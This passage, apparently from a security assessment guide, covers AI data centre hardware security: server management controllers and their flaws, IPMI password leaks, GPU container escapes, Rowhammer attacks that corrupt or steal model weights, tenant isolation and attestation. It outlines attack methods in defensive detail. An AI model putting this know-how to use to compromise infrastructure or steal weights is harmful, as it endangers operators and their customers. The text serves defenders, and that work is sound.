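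The controller runs on standby power, which the server's power supply provides whenever it has mains electricity. It starts before the server's main processors and keeps running after they shut down. Staff who switch off a suspicious server therefore leave its controller running and connected to the network until they cut the mains supply.

Security software on a server can inspect only what the operating system can reach, which does not include the programs running on the controller. It might notice their side effects, such as an unexpected restart or a new USB drive, but unexpected restarts happen every day in a large AI data centre. Some controllers can also read the server's memory without help from software on the server. In 2019, researchers used an HPE controller in this way to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked.

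The controller keeps its firmware, settings and accounts in a separate flash memory chip on the motherboard, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks does not change them. A firmware update should replace malicious code, but a compromised controller handles its own updates and reports its own version number. Malware called iLOBleed, which researchers found in HPE's iLO 4 controllers in 2021, faked the installation of updates and remained on the controller. It could also wipe the server's disks. According to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, HP had released a fix four years earlier for the flaw that let the attackers in, but the victims had not installed it.

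Controllers normally check that a new firmware image is genuine before installing it. TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) reported that the security firm Binarly had found two ways to get malicious firmware past this check on Supermicro boards. One bypassed a fix Supermicro had issued earlier the same year. An investigator who suspects a controller therefore needs evidence from outside it, such as the flash chip's contents read with separate equipment.

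The map also needs an arrow from each server to its controller. Moore lists three kinds of internal connection that let the server act on the controller and two that let the controller act on the server. Neither machine authenticates the other. On many models, software with full control of the server can create a controller account without knowing any controller password. Customers have that control when they rent a whole physical server, an arrangement called bare metal. In *A Historic First*, the firmware security company Eclypsium recalls showing in 2019 that an attacker could leave malicious controller firmware on such a server for the next customer. Moore reports that bare-metal providers now disable the main internal channel for this reason.

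### When the separate management network is not separate

Diagrams usually show the controller with its own network port, cabled to a switch on the management network. Many motherboards also let the controller share the server's ordinary network port. The network card picks out the traffic addressed to the controller and passes it across the motherboard. The controller and the server then share one cable, one switch port and one set of access rules, which were written for the server.

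The controller is then on the server's network, even if the network diagram shows otherwise. An intruder can connect to it without passing through the firewall in front of the management network.

An assessor cannot settle this by inspecting the cabling once. Moore found that a management command can move a controller between the dedicated and shared ports. The command requires an administrator account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco equipment, but only a lower-ranking operator account on Huawei's. Some boards also move to the shared port automatically if the dedicated port has no cable. The assessor should read the current setting from each controller and compare it with the network switch's records. A server port with an unexpected second hardware address may have a controller behind it, although virtual machines can produce the same pattern.

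Even a correctly cabled controller often has a private network link to its own server inside the case. An intruder who controls one model server can use this link to reach its controller, then move to other controllers on the management network and into the servers they control. This path bypasses the firewall rules between the servers. If the site keeps 1,000 controllers on one network segment with no barriers between them, an intruder who takes over one can connect to the other 999.

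### Nvidia's study of AMI firmware

Many server makers adapt their controller firmware from MegaRAC, a product of the American company AMI, so one mistake by AMI can appear in servers from many brands. Nvidia, whose DGX H100 AI servers rely on management controllers, had its security researchers attack a widely used AMI firmware package. They presented the work at the DEF CON security conference in 2023, and Nvidia summarises it in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

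The researchers had only the finished firmware, not AMI's source code. They found 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for nine. One flaw let an attacker run code on the controller during a login attempt, before the controller checked any password. The exploit was not difficult to write, because the firmware lacked protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years, such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses. The firmware encrypted its list of passwords but stored the keys beside the list.

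The researchers then used the controller to take over the server. They used the remote screen and keyboard to change how the server started, which gave them a command line without a server password. The server's disk was unencrypted. Secure Boot, a feature that lets a server start only from software with an approved signature, was off on the test machine, but they confirmed that they could turn it off from the controller by changing the data on the chip that stores the server's boot settings.

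The study shows that an intruder who had taken over the controller could defeat protections on the server. It cannot show how many servers were open to attack, because some of the nine exploits required a controller login and the team examined only one firmware package. AMI fixed the flaws. Nvidia published its notices at the same time as AMI so that Nvidia's customers would not have to wait for every other server maker.

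### CVE-2024-54085 and the slow route of a fix

Eclypsium found a more serious flaw, CVE-2024-54085, while checking AMI's fix for an earlier one. It affects Redfish, a newer web-based standard for managing servers. An attacker could forge part of a web request so that the controller treated it as a message from its own server and accepted it without a password. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

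An attacker could then control the server, install malware, change its firmware or damage it physically with unsafe voltage settings. Eclypsium also warned that an attacker could make every controller on the same network segment restart its server repeatedly, and that the operators could not stop this remotely. This would be an easier way to halt a training run than attacking the training software.

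AMI's firmware is in equipment from at least eleven companies, including Dell, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and Nvidia, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*. The article lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as the makers of servers confirmed to be affected. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* lists HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia accelerators, among the models the company tested. The US vulnerability database, which NIST runs, also lists several NetApp products, mostly storage equipment.

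AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware, test it on each model and publish the result before data centre operators could install it. Field Effect's *ASUS issues own patch for severe AMI MegaRAC vulnerability* (2025) reported ASUS's patch on 23 April, six weeks after AMI's release. The next day, Network World (2025) described the makers' patches as "slowly trickling out". Operators then had to take servers out of service to install them, which is expensive during a training run.

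A buyer's records may not show which servers need the fix. According to Network World, HPE uses its own iLO controllers in its mainstream ProLiant servers but MegaRAC in its Cray and Apollo lines. An inventory that lists only "HPE" therefore can't identify the affected servers. The affected firmware was MegaRAC SP-X version 12 before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5, though server makers often use their own version numbers.

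On 25 June 2025, three and a half months after AMI's fix, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. Eclypsium says it was the first management-controller flaw on the list. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix the flaw or stop using the product. *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), MITRE's public record of the flaw, includes CISA's assessment that attackers could automate the attack. The catalogue entry does not name attackers or victims, so it is not evidence that anyone used the flaw in an AI data centre.

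Slashdot's *Hackable Intel and Lenovo Hardware That Went Undetected For 5 Years* describes a flaw in an open-source component that had spread into controller firmware for Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro servers. Some of the affected Intel and Lenovo hardware will never receive a fix, so an operator who keeps such a machine has to treat its controller as permanently vulnerable.

### Moore's scan of the internet and of corporate networks

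For his 2026 talk, Moore measured how many controllers and similar devices were reachable from the public internet. His team began with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and ran separate searches for 79 classes of equipment. After removing duplicates, they had 170,869 addresses. They checked 63 network ports on each and sent a few commands that need no login, and 126,151 of the addresses answered.

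Of those, Moore judged 27,796 (22%) to be decoys, which security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. When his software identified a decoy, it recorded it and skipped the remaining tests. He kept the decoys in the total, so his percentages of all devices would be higher if he excluded them. Management controllers made up 83,659 of the total.

The scan's main test concerned the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), an older protocol for controlling servers remotely. In version 2.0, from 2004, the controller sends the person logging in a password verifier, a value calculated partly from the account's password, before they have proved their identity. An attacker who knows a valid user name can collect the verifier and test guesses against it on their own computers, where failed guesses don't lock the account. The specification requires the controller to send the verifier,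 so any controller that follows IPMI 2.0 correctly has this weakness. The researcher Dan Farmer drew attention to it in 2013.

Moore also tested an anonymised sample of devices from inside corporate networks. The percentages in the table are shares of the devices that responded to IPMI requests.

| Result | Public internet | Corporate sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the population | 126,151 | 130,448 |
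| Answered IPMI | 40,634 | 72,996 |
| Gave a password verifier to anyone who asked | 24,129 (59.4%) | 61,817 (84.7%) |
| Accepted a login without an identity | 7,614 (18.7%) | 3,239 (4.4%) |
| Opened a session without a password | 697 (1.7%) | 1,576 (2.2%) |

The share of internet devices that gave out a verifier depends heavily on the denominator. The 24,129 that did are 59.4% of the devices that answered IPMI, about 25% of all the devices Moore thought were real, and 19% of everything that answered. Elsewhere in the talk, Moore counts 50,945 IPMI devices and 23,288 verifiers, which gives 46%.

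The number of exposed devices is more certain than the percentage, because two teams that searched in different ways both found about 24,000. Lava, a data centre security company, separately counted 24,650 controllers giving out verifiers among the 36,872 it could reach, according to *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026). Lava also found a ransom note on the screen of an exposed HPE controller, Techzine reported.

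Switching off IPMI would remove this weakness, but attackers would still have other ways in. Redfish responded on 84,765 of the internet devices Moore studied, twice as many as IPMI. Encryption was also often poor. On 13,669 devices, the private key meant to prove the controller's identity was also in firmware that anyone could download, so an attacker could impersonate the controller.

Moore then estimated the share of devices an attacker could take over without logging in. Counting only previously known flaws, it was 2.0% on the internet and 8.3% in the corporate sample. Adding the new flaws from his own research raised it to 22.9% and 29.2%. At DEF CON, Moore presented a count that included default and weak passwords, with higher starting figures but similar final ones, 21% and 30%. The devices had not changed, so an operator who ranked them as low risk in July because they had no known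 flaw would have been wrong about tens of thousands of machines.

### What the results mean for an AI data centre

The scan does not measure how well AI data centres protect their controllers. Moore's team could locate the server behind only 2,758 of 87,735 controllers, so they could rarely tell what work the servers were doing. A careful operator's controllers do not appear in an internet scan. Moore also warns of "strong survivor bias" in the internet figures. One plausible reason is that the easiest targets soon go offline, because attackers break them or their owners take them down.

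The results do show that an intruder who reaches an IPMI 2.0 controller in an AI data centre can get password verifiers from it, just as from one on the public internet. The corporate sample is the closer comparison, because an intruder on an internal network is in the same position as Moore's scanner. But the sample covers ordinary company equipment, and outsiders cannot check how representative it is.

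An internet scan can miss most of the controllers that still use their factory password. HPE gives each server its own password, printed on a label. On many older machines the password is eight digits, so there are 100 million possibilities, and one graphics processor can try them all in seconds. Moore found 694 HPE controllers in 84 organisations still using the factory password, and only six were on the public internet. Of the 694, 269 had the last firmware version that HPE released for their generation, so up-to-date firmware did not mean that anyone had changed the password.

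Almost all of the 694 belonged to older generations. Moore found one case among 4,185 iLO 5 controllers and none among 2,342 iLO 6 controllers. These low counts may not mean that an AI company's new equipment is safe, because newer passwords mix letters and digits, and Moore says his team never searched the 1.8 trillion possibilities this allows. Lava showed that it could recover factory passwords from modern HPE and Supermicro hardware in an hour or less, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026). Trying 1.8 trillion passwords in an hour takes 500 million guesses a second, which is realistic for modern graphics processors.

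AI data centre operators can test their own controllers with OOBscan, the scanner Moore has released as free software. Running it only from the internet would have the same weakness as the public scans. Running it from an office laptop, a model server and the management network as well is a better test, because the results show which connections on the map actually exist.

### The search for new flaws with AI

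Moore's team found the new flaws by using AI models to unpack and analyse 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. The models processed 38 billion tokens in about a month, nearly all of them from text they had already processed. The team tried to disprove each suspected flaw by running the firmware in simulation and then, in some cases, on nine real servers.

Most of the leads were wrong. An early count listed 620, and the work ended with 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, of which Moore rated nine critical and 14 high. When the team gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware, all eight reported the same six of the twelve weaknesses on the team's list, but two weaknesses turned up in only one model's answers. A company that checks firmware with a single model may miss flaws that an attacker with several models would find.

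Most of the 123 findings require a login, but Moore describes four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, that give an attacker administrator access without one. TechSpot points out that an attacker can use a flaw of this kind to get in and then exploit the flaws that need a login. An attacker with some access can also install an older, vulnerable version of the firmware, so a patched controller is safer if it blocks downgrades.

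runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, Supermicro's controllers, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC and AMI MegaRAC. OpenBMC, an open-source system, may matter most to AI companies. Moore says that Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro have products based on it, as do the largest cloud operators. On 15 September 2026, todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, a runZero post that shares the talk's title, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login and raise their privileges.

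Moore's team drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors, and many of the fixes will have to go through the same slow process as AMI's. Attackers can also use AI to search firmware. Exploit development took only 6% of the tokens in Moore's project, while measuring the results at scale took half. An attacker targeting one data centre could skip most of that measurement.

### Console servers and remote keyboards

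Routers and switches often have a serial port, a simple connection for typing commands when the network is down. A serial console server connects to dozens of these ports so that engineers can use them remotely. Many console servers also have a cellular modem, so they still work when the site's main connection fails. Moore's internet scan found 6,345 console servers.

On the map, a console server has an arrow to every device on its serial ports, including firewalls that its traffic might otherwise have to pass through. In *Compromising the Out-of-Band Management Plane*, Cerne (2026) reported a flaw in Opengear's CM7100 console servers, CVE-2026-102212, that lets an attacker take full control without logging in. Researchers at the security company Armadin used the flaw on a test device to reach every machine on its serial ports. They had found it by asking an AI model to send the firmware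 many malformed requests, which exposed the flaw within minutes. Opengear has released a fix.

An IP KVM is a small box that plugs into a computer's screen and keyboard sockets so that someone can operate the computer over a network. It gives a machine without a management controller some of the abilities that a controller would provide. In March 2026, Goodin (2026) reported flaws in IP KVMs from four manufacturers. Moore told Goodin that an attacker who compromises a KVM can often easily take over the attached computer, even if that computer is well protected against network attacks. A technician can install a KVM in a few minutes and forget to remove it, so it may be missing from the equipment list. Eclypsium and runZero both advise companies to scan their networks for forgotten KVMs.

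### Boot chips, network cards and storage controllers

When a server starts, its processors first run boot firmware, usually UEFI, from a chip on the motherboard. This firmware prepares the hardware and loads the operating system, so malicious code in it runs before any security software. Guo and Tomlinson consider firmware threats among the most significant facing AI data centres. They say UEFI attacks are feasible when someone has full access to a bare-metal server or has already taken over the management controller. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reported in October that an exploit for a newly revealed UEFI flaw was circulating and targeted servers and data centres.

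Network cards and storage controllers run firmware too. Malicious firmware in a network card could copy or alter unencrypted traffic, and cards that support direct memory access may also reach parts of the server's memory. A compromised storage controller could change files as it reads or writes them, unless the server encrypts the files and checks them for changes.

A server's components can also threaten its management controller. The controller requests descriptions from the network card, power supply and other components over an internal connection, and Moore found that nothing on this connection verifies which device is replying. A faulty reply can trigger flaws in the controller's own software. A second-hand card, or one altered before delivery, could therefore attack the controller from inside the case.

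An operator with thousands of identical servers can compare them. If 999 servers have the same firmware in their network cards and one does not, someone should examine that card. The comparison should use cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, since malicious code can report a false version number. Comparing servers will not help if the attacker has changed the firmware on all of them, so the operator also needs the manufacturer's fingerprint for each version.

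### Questions for the inventory

A site with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers and at least as many management controllers. If staff update 99% of them, 125 remain vulnerable, and the inventory has to show which ones. For each controller, it should answer these questions:

| Question | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|
| Which board and firmware is it? | The exact model, the firmware's original developer and the installed version |
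| Which networks can reach it today? | The current port setting, the switch's records and connection tests from several networks |
| Which services answer? | A scan for IPMI, Redfish, web pages, remote screens and other logins, compared with the approved list |
| Who can log in? | Every account and key, including those of monitoring tools and suppliers, and proof that staff have replaced factory passwords |
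| Can the server change it? | A test from the server's operating system, using an account with full control |
| Who supplies its fixes, and until when? | A named company, a support end date and the delay on recent fixes |
| Is its firmware genuine? | A fingerprint that matches the manufacturer's, from a source other than the controller itself |
| Will it accept older firmware? | A downgrade test on a spare machine |
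| Who would notice a change? | Logs of logins, settings and updates on a separate system that someone monitors |
| What happens when it leaves the site? | A record that staff erased or destroyed its flash memory |

An answer to the question about logins needs to cover built-in keys and low-privilege accounts as well as administrators. In one Huawei product, Moore found a built-in key that gave full control and still worked after a password reset. In most of the firmware he examined, the lowest privilege level was enough, at least in theory, to open the server's text console.

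Discarded servers can expose passwords because IPMI requires the controller to store them in a form it can recover. CISA's 2013 alert *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* advised owners to destroy the flash chip or motherboard if the maker provided no way to erase the passwords. If an operator uses one password for all 12,500 controllers, a single discarded motherboard could reveal it.

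A company that rents its servers usually has to ask the cloud operator for these results, including the date of each test and the number of controllers tested. Until it has an answer for a group of servers, it should mark their controllers on its map as presumed reachable from the servers' network.

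## Checking accelerators and the boundaries between tenants

A company that rents accelerators usually shares something with the operator's other customers, whether the accelerator itself, the server around it, or only the network and storage. Each arrangement relies on a different boundary to keep tenants apart, so an assessor first has to find out which arrangement a site uses.

### How customers come to share machines

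Customers whose programs run in containers share the most with one another. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and one server can run many containers under a single operating system. The kernel, the core of that operating system, limits which files, memory and devices each container can use, so an intruder who takes over the kernel controls every container on the server.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs several on one server and divides the processors and memory between them, so a tenant who controls their own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach another tenant. If a virtual machine uses a real accelerator, the server also needs an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the server's memory a device can read or write. Without one, a tenant could use the accelerator to read another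 tenant's memory.

A bare-metal customer has the whole server until the rental ends, so the main boundary between one customer and the next is the operator's clean-up. It has to cover management controllers and other firmware, where a customer's changes can persist after the rental. Bare-metal customers may still share the accelerator fabric and storage.

Tenants can also share a single accelerator. With time-slicing, their programs take turns. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service runs programs from several users at once. Its Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the accelerator's memory so that each tenant has separate channels to it.

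Engineers disagree about how well virtual machines protect accelerators. Linux normally requires an IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can access, before it will assign a GPU to a virtual machine. Hedgehog, a network vendor, argues that virtual machines need the IOMMU switched off to get full speed from GPUs, which removes this protection and leaves the network as the strongest boundary. That claim is too broad given the Linux requirement, and Hedgehog has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

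In KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), the engineer Landon Clipp describes building a service that runs tenants' containers inside virtual machines. Virtual machines with eight GPUs at first took more than 30 minutes to start, and Clipp cut that to minutes, partly by using a newer Linux interface to the IOMMU. Clipp also had to divide the NVLink connections that join the GPUs among the tenants, and used a trusted virtual machine to manage those connections. That machine needs its own node on the map, because an intruder who controlled it could change how the tenants' GPUs are connected.

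If an operator says it uses virtual machines, the assessor therefore also needs to know the IOMMU setting on every server and who controls the NVLink partitions.

### What users, model owners and operators need from one another

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to an AI company's model, which runs on a cloud operator's servers. This is an example of the "Trust Dilemma" that Guo and Tomlinson describe.

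| Party | What it wants to protect | What the other two could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (user) | Patient records and questions | The AI company could keep the records; the operator could read them from memory |
| AI company (model owner) | Weights and algorithms | The operator could copy or alter the weights; the hospital could train an imitation on the answers |
| Cloud operator | Its machines and other customers | Either could run hostile code on the servers |

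Hostile code can do damage without breaking out of its container. Guo and Tomlinson also list tenants crowding others out of shared resources, deliberately overloading the power supply or cooling, and using side-channel attacks to infer another tenant's secrets from clues such as timing.

A measure that protects one party can expose another. To detect distillation, Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' queries and the model's answers, but the log would contain the patient records that the hospital wanted to keep private. Encryption that hides a tenant's work from the operator also hides any attack the tenant is preparing. The three parties have to agree in advance who may see what, and each needs some evidence that the others are complying.

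### The flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit

The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPUs in a server, and many cloud services depend on it. *NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz researchers used at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025.

When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small program outside the container with full privileges on the server. That program accepted settings from the container's own files, so a malicious container could make it run the attacker's code and give the attacker full control of the server. The attack needed only a very short configuration file and one malicious program.

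The most exposed services were those that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. A malicious customer could have read, stolen or altered the data and models of everyone else on the server. Wiz had previously used similar flaws to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Servers without an internet connection were also at risk, because an attacker who could alter a company's stored container images could have used the flaw.

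Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (July 2025) told customers to update the toolkit and the GPU Operator, which installs it across a cluster. Toolkit version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, and customers who could not update immediately could switch off the feature that contained it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and includes CISA's assessment of 18 July, which listed no known attacks.

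MITRE lists GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0 as affected. Wiz also includes 25.3.1, although its own instructions suggest that this version contained the fix. An assessor can avoid relying on either list by checking the toolkit version on each server.

Wiz had reported a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, and another appeared on 1 July 2026 with a score of 8.5, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). The 2026 flaw was a race condition, in which an attacker changes something between the software checking it and using it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions through 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed. An operator that promptly fixed the 2025 flaw but then stopped updating would have been vulnerable to the 2026 one.

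Wiz's researchers conclude that containers should never be the only barrier between tenants, and recommend adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. Three serious flaws in one toolkit within about two years support that advice.

### Virtual machines and a break-in at NHN Cloud

Virtual machines can also fail to isolate tenants. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw that let a virtual machine read its host server's memory in live sandboxes (isolated spaces for running untrusted code) at Vercel, a cloud company. Researchers ran their own code on the host only in laboratory tests, but reading the host's memory could be enough to steal any passwords or model weights it held.

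Intruders used flaws in Nvidia's GPU drivers to breach containers and a hypervisor in the Gwangju region of NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, and installed malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026). NHN Cloud logged the first attempt on 29 November and announced the attack on 6 December. It found traces of outside communication involving some customers' machines on a compromised hypervisor, but had not confirmed that personal data had left its systems.

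The company did not name the flaws. Nvidia had published five serious driver flaws on 30 September, but ThreatRoundup could not establish whether the intruders used any of them. The case still shows that attackers as well as researchers now use GPU software to cross the boundary between tenants. GPU drivers therefore need updating as urgently as firewalls, even though updates interrupt work on the accelerators.

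### GPUHammer and its effect on models

An attacker can also cross a boundary by disturbing the memory hardware. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Reading one row of bits rapidly can make charge leak in nearby rows until a bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker change data without permission to write to it.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested.

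In the main experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns using the card, and the victim's model stayed in memory between turns. The card's error correction was off. The attack also relied on a popular memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker place the model on a weak spot in memory.

The victim ran five image-recognition models with two-byte weights. The researchers tested four bit flips on each model. They made 50 attempts per flip, moved the model to a new position each time and reported the worst result. Two of the flips cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. The best model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.02%. The other two flips had almost no effect.

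The difference comes from the way computers store these numbers. A weight consists of a sign, a fraction and an exponent, which is the power of two that multiplies the fraction. The harmful flips changed the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1. This added 16 to the exponent, which multiplied the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 would become about 3,277. The harmless flips landed in the fraction and could change a weight by at most about 6%.

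Reporting the worst of 50 attempts overstates how reliable a single attempt would be, but with one of the harmful bit flips, the average loss of accuracy exceeded 99% after eight attempts. The models were image classifiers choosing among 1,000 categories, so 0.1% accuracy is no better than guessing, and an operator would soon notice it. As tested, GPUHammer would disrupt a service rather than secretly tamper with it. Lin and colleagues did not test it on language models.

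### Later attacks on accelerator memory

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), from the same University of Toronto group, describe a later attack that also allows theft. It targets the card's page tables, which record the memory each program may use, rather than the weights. One well-placed bit flip gave their program access to all the memory on an A6000, and they read out a language model's weights and another program's secret keys. They also changed a single instruction in a mathematics library, which cut image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without altering the weights, so a check of the weights would not have detected the attack.

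The researchers then took over the whole server, even with the IOMMU on. The card's error correction was off again, but this was realistic because two cloud providers, which they did not name, rented out such cards with it off by default. Turning it on uses about 6% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%.

Error correction stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach. It can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two, but three can pass unnoticed. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced so many bit flips that two or three sometimes landed in the same block. On the A6000, the number of flips per gigabyte rose from 16 in the 2025 study to 114,488.

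With error correction on, the card suffered about one unrepairable error an hour. Each error stopped every program until someone reset the card, so an attacker could keep a cloud server out of service for nearly a quarter of the time. The researchers also gained full control of the server after about four days of preparation. With the IOMMU on as well, this required a rare triple bit flip, which they found. Their three other card models were in a cloud where customers could not turn on error correction.

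None of these attacks has worked on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most large AI clusters use. The researchers caused no flips in the HBM cards they tested, or in GDDR6X cards and newer GDDR6 cards. The published attacks therefore mainly threaten cheaper cards that companies rent for development or for serving small models. But the negative results cover only the patterns the researchers tried, and the number of flips researchers could cause on the A6000 grew about 7,000-fold in little more than a year.

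In August, OSG (2026), a research computing network, passed on Nvidia's updated advice to use error correction and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. Monitoring also has gaps. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's count of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand.

An inventory of accelerators should record each card's memory type, its error-correction setting and how tenants share it. Giving each tenant a whole card stops tenants from changing each other's data in the card's memory. Where the hardware supports it, the Multi-Instance GPU feature should do the same by keeping tenants' data in separate sections of memory. With either measure, a card could still be used to attack the server, so the IOMMU still matters.

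### Data left in accelerator memory

When a program ends, its data can remain in the accelerator's memory until something overwrites it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next tenant may be able to read this data if the operator has not cleared it properly. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory could hold almost a fifth of a one-terabyte model, along with users' questions and the model's answers.

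Clearing 192 gigabytes of memory by overwriting it takes about a twentieth of a second at four terabytes a second, a plausible speed for HBM. The harder part is making sure the memory is cleared every time, including after a crash, a forced restart or the sudden end of a rental.

Disks have the same problem. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which runs customers' programs on its network, disclosed that its container service could have exposed data left on disks by earlier workloads. Researchers at the company Accomplish had found the flaw. The case shows that even a large, experienced operator can fail to erase one customer's data before another uses the same hardware.

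An operator can use two accounts to test whether it clears an accelerator's memory between tenants. The first account fills the memory with a recognisable pattern and stops. The second takes the same accelerator and searches for the pattern. The operator should repeat the test for each way a job can end, and for the server's main memory and local disks. A tenant who cannot see the results can reduce the risk by overwriting the memory before giving up the machine, although this won't help if the program crashes first.

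### Confidential computing and attestation, step by step

Encryption usually protects data on disks and networks, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing protects it during the work. The hardware creates an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the operator's staff and software are not supposed to be able to read. Attestation lets the model's owner check that area before sending anything valuable to it. On a rented server with an Nvidia accelerator, the process works roughly like this:

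1. In the factory, the chip maker gives each accelerator a unique secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the accelerator starts, a protected part of the chip called the root of trust calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware.
3. The server's processor starts the owner's virtual machine in encrypted memory that the hypervisor cannot read, and records fingerprints of the software that it starts with.
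4. The owner sends a random number. The processor and the accelerator each return a signed report containing the number and their fingerprints. The number proves that the reports are new.
5. The owner's software checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and the fingerprints against a list of approved versions.
6. If everything matches, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can use it.
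7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection.

Fetching the reports achieves nothing if the owner releases the key regardless of what they contain. An assessor should ask for a demonstration on a spare server with outdated firmware. If that server gets the key, the check in step 5 isn't working.

This arrangement also keeps other tenants off the accelerator. In the version Lin and colleagues considered in 2025, a confidential virtual machine has one or more whole GPUs to itself, so another customer cannot use GPUHammer against its data.

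### What attestation cannot prove

A matching fingerprint shows only that the firmware is an approved version. If researchers find a serious flaw in that version, the accelerator will keep passing the check until the owner removes it from the approved list. The owner therefore has to update the list as promptly as an operator updates its firewalls.

Attestation protects the model's owner from the operator more easily than it protects the user from the model's owner. In the hospital example, the hospital can learn the fingerprint of the AI company's software, but unless someone it trusts has examined that software, it can't tell from the fingerprint whether the software stores patient records.

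Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code, according to a March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. An attacker who defeats that protection in an Intel or AMD processor may therefore expose data on the accelerator as well. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the server's access to their memory, whatever software the server runs. Buyers of any newer generation should ask the maker whether the accelerator can do this by itself.

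Commercial suppliers of confidential computing exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. The technology is supposed to remove the need to trust the operator, but on a rented site the operator's and landlord's staff can open the rack. It can protect model weights from an administrator working remotely, but the owner can't count on it against a skilled technician with tools and time beside the server.

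Another gap is that an attacker might combine several authorised operations in the programs that run on the accelerator so that together they send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in two remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that does not require the owner to trust the server's processor and also attests the order of the tasks. The other is to allow only larger programs that someone has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. A company could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but it would make the software more complicated.

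For the most sensitive models, their draft also calls for encrypting connections between accelerators and physically protecting the cores and memory where data is unencrypted. They warn that such features take years to develop, and that a customer has to approach the chip maker while it is still designing the chip. An AI company that needs these features by 2028 or 2029 can't wait until the next product is announced to ask for them.

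### Shared machine, whole server or own site

The table compares the main ways an AI company can obtain accelerators.

| Attack path | Shared machine | Whole rented server | Own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer escapes from a container or virtual machine | Open | Closed on that server | Closed, unless the company rents out capacity |
| An earlier customer altered the firmware | Less likely, since tenants normally can't reach it | Open unless the operator checks and restores it | Closed for new equipment |
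| A later customer reads leftover data | Open whenever a job ends | Open when the rental ends | Closed until the equipment leaves the site |
| A neighbour attacks through the shared fabric or storage | Open | Open if the operator separates customers poorly | Closed |
| An intruder uses the cloud operator's administrator accounts | Open; attestation reduces the risk | Open; attestation reduces the risk | Closed, but the company's own administrators have the same power |
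| Someone tampers with the hardware | Operator's and landlord's staff can reach it | Operator's and landlord's staff can reach it | The company's staff and contractors can reach it |
| A known flaw stays unfixed | The operator is responsible for most updates | The operator updates firmware; the customer updates drivers and the toolkit | The company is responsible for all updates |

Renting a whole server instead of sharing one closes the attack paths between customers that Wiz's researchers and the Rowhammer studies demonstrated. It also gives each customer much more control over the hardware, which makes the operator's firmware checks between rentals more important. A whole server is usually the better choice for valuable weights, because the operator can inspect the firmware at a known moment, whereas a hostile customer on a shared machine can attack at any time.

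A company that owns its site gives up the cloud operator's security team. A small AI company may take longer than a large cloud operator to install an urgent driver update. Owning a site makes sense as a security measure only if the company can staff that work, and for most companies renting a whole server with working attestation is probably safer.

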